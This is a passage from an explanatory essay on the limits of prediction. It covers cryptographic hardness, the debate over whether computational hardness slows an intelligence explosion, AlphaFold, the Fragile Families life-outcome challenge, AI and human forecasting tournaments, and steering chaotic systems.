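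A program with the key can compute the output for any 128-digit input in 128 steps. A learner without the key can choose as many inputs as it has time for and see every output, but it will still do almost no better than chance on a new input. If it could do better, its method could be used to efficiently distinguish the generator's output from random digits, which is assumed to be impossible.

A few outputs normally contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key, so Solomonoff's ideal learner would soon find it. But a computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Asking questions, which made Angluin's hidden machines learnable, barely helps a learner find the key.

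This result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. The result also doesn't show that nature contains such functions. People design ciphers to hide every useful pattern, but most natural systems were not shaped by any comparable pressure to hide patterns.

### Problems that are hard only in general

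The technologist Ramez Naam used computational hardness to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. Suppose that making a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work. An AI twice as capable as its creators could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as those creators, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own ability.

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. No known method can efficiently find the shortest route through every possible large set of cities. Yet programs have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go are also hard in general, but machines have surpassed people at both. An AI system can also use more computers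 or faster programs than its rivals, and a small advantage in solving problems can have large consequences.

This is a good answer to the claim that hardness will keep AI close to the human level. It is a weaker answer to the limits on prediction, because an approximation is useful only when a nearly correct answer is nearly as good as the correct one. A delivery route that is 0.05 percent too long costs a company almost nothing, but a decryption key with one wrong digit is useless. Gwern's best reply on codes is that attackers rarely have to break them, because they can steal the key, tamper with the computer or exploit faulty software.

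Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, turned out to be easier in practice. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Finding the best shape for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models of folding. But in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in CASP, the field's blind test, with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

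AlphaFold did not solve protein folding in general. A cell needs proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has mostly eliminated chains that don't. Evolution has also left clues to a protein's shape in the different versions that related species carry. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other. AlphaFold learned to use these clues together with structures that laboratories had measured. Its predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and many proteins have no single fixed shape to predict.

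### Predicting people's lives

Individual lives have been much harder to predict than proteins. Matthew Salganik, who ran the earlier experiment on hit songs, organised a large test with his colleagues called the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020).

The data came from a study of American children born around 2000. It covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The score was

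R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores about 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than the error from predicting the average for every child. The best submissions used machine learning but did only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

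The teams could train on only about 2,100 families, roughly one for every six variables, so a shortage of examples is one possible explanation. To look for others, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They distinguish learning error, which arises when an algorithm has too few examples to find a pattern in the data, from irreducible error, which remains however many families the study includes because the survey did not or could not record something that mattered.

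A better algorithm or a larger study would reduce only the learning error. More detailed records, from schools or phones for example, could reduce some of the other kind of error, but collecting them would considerably reduce privacy. And a forecaster could not learn from any record made at age nine that a parent will die in an accident three years later. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

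### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for public events such as elections and economic figures. Organisers often grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

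In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI model on its ForecastBench test, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 (lower is better). The two groups had answered different questions, so the comparison relied on a statistical correction for difficulty. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a margin of error of a year or more. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which most entrants are human. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

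Even an ideal forecaster can't reach a score of zero on uncertain events. If a kind of event happens 70 percent of the time, and nothing knowable beforehand shows which cases will be the exceptions, the best possible forecast is always 70 percent, and its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years ahead. AI may extend that horizon by noticing evidence that people miss, but today's models are too new to have been tested on questions that take five years to resolve.

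### Steering what nobody can forecast

People can sometimes control a system without being able to predict it. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that score points and return it to them. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits players' abilities. A commenter on his essay *You can't predict a game of pinball*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that control usually consists of avoiding such situations. There is a limit to how well anyone can predict the ball, but good players score highly without reaching it.

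A machine that could nudge the ball could keep it between the discs indefinitely, despite the chaos. Suppose it measures the ball's position to within 0.1 mm. If it then leaves the ball alone, the error exceeds the radius of a disc within four bounces. But if it measures and corrects the ball's course after every bounce, the error grows only to about 0.5 mm between corrections, by Heninger's figures.

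Chaos can even reduce the force needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 to a comet, a trip it wasn't designed for. They needed only small engine burns and several close passes by the Moon.

The mathematician John von Neumann expected people to predict the stable processes in nature and control the unstable ones, according to a paraphrase in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. To control the weather, someone would have to measure the atmosphere often and precisely, work out the right push before errors grew too large, and apply enough force to make a difference. A small push months in advance might prevent a hurricane or cause one, and nobody could tell which. Controlling people is harder in another way, because they can notice the attempt and resist it, often with good reason.

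Changing the part of a system that matters is usually easier than predicting the whole system. A dam, for example, can keep the river below it flowing fairly steadily even though nobody can forecast next winter's storms.

Another approach is to find an action that works whatever happens. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a farmer has to plant before knowing which is coming. One crop earns $100 in a wet year and $20 in a dry one, and another earns $30 and $90. Each averages $60 a year. With a perfect forecast, the farmer would always choose the right crop and average $95, a gain of $35. If a plant breeder develops a crop that earns $75 in any weather, the farmer gains $15 a year, more than 40 percent of the gain from a perfect forecast. The breeder can develop it by watering some test plots and keeping others dry, without predicting the weather.
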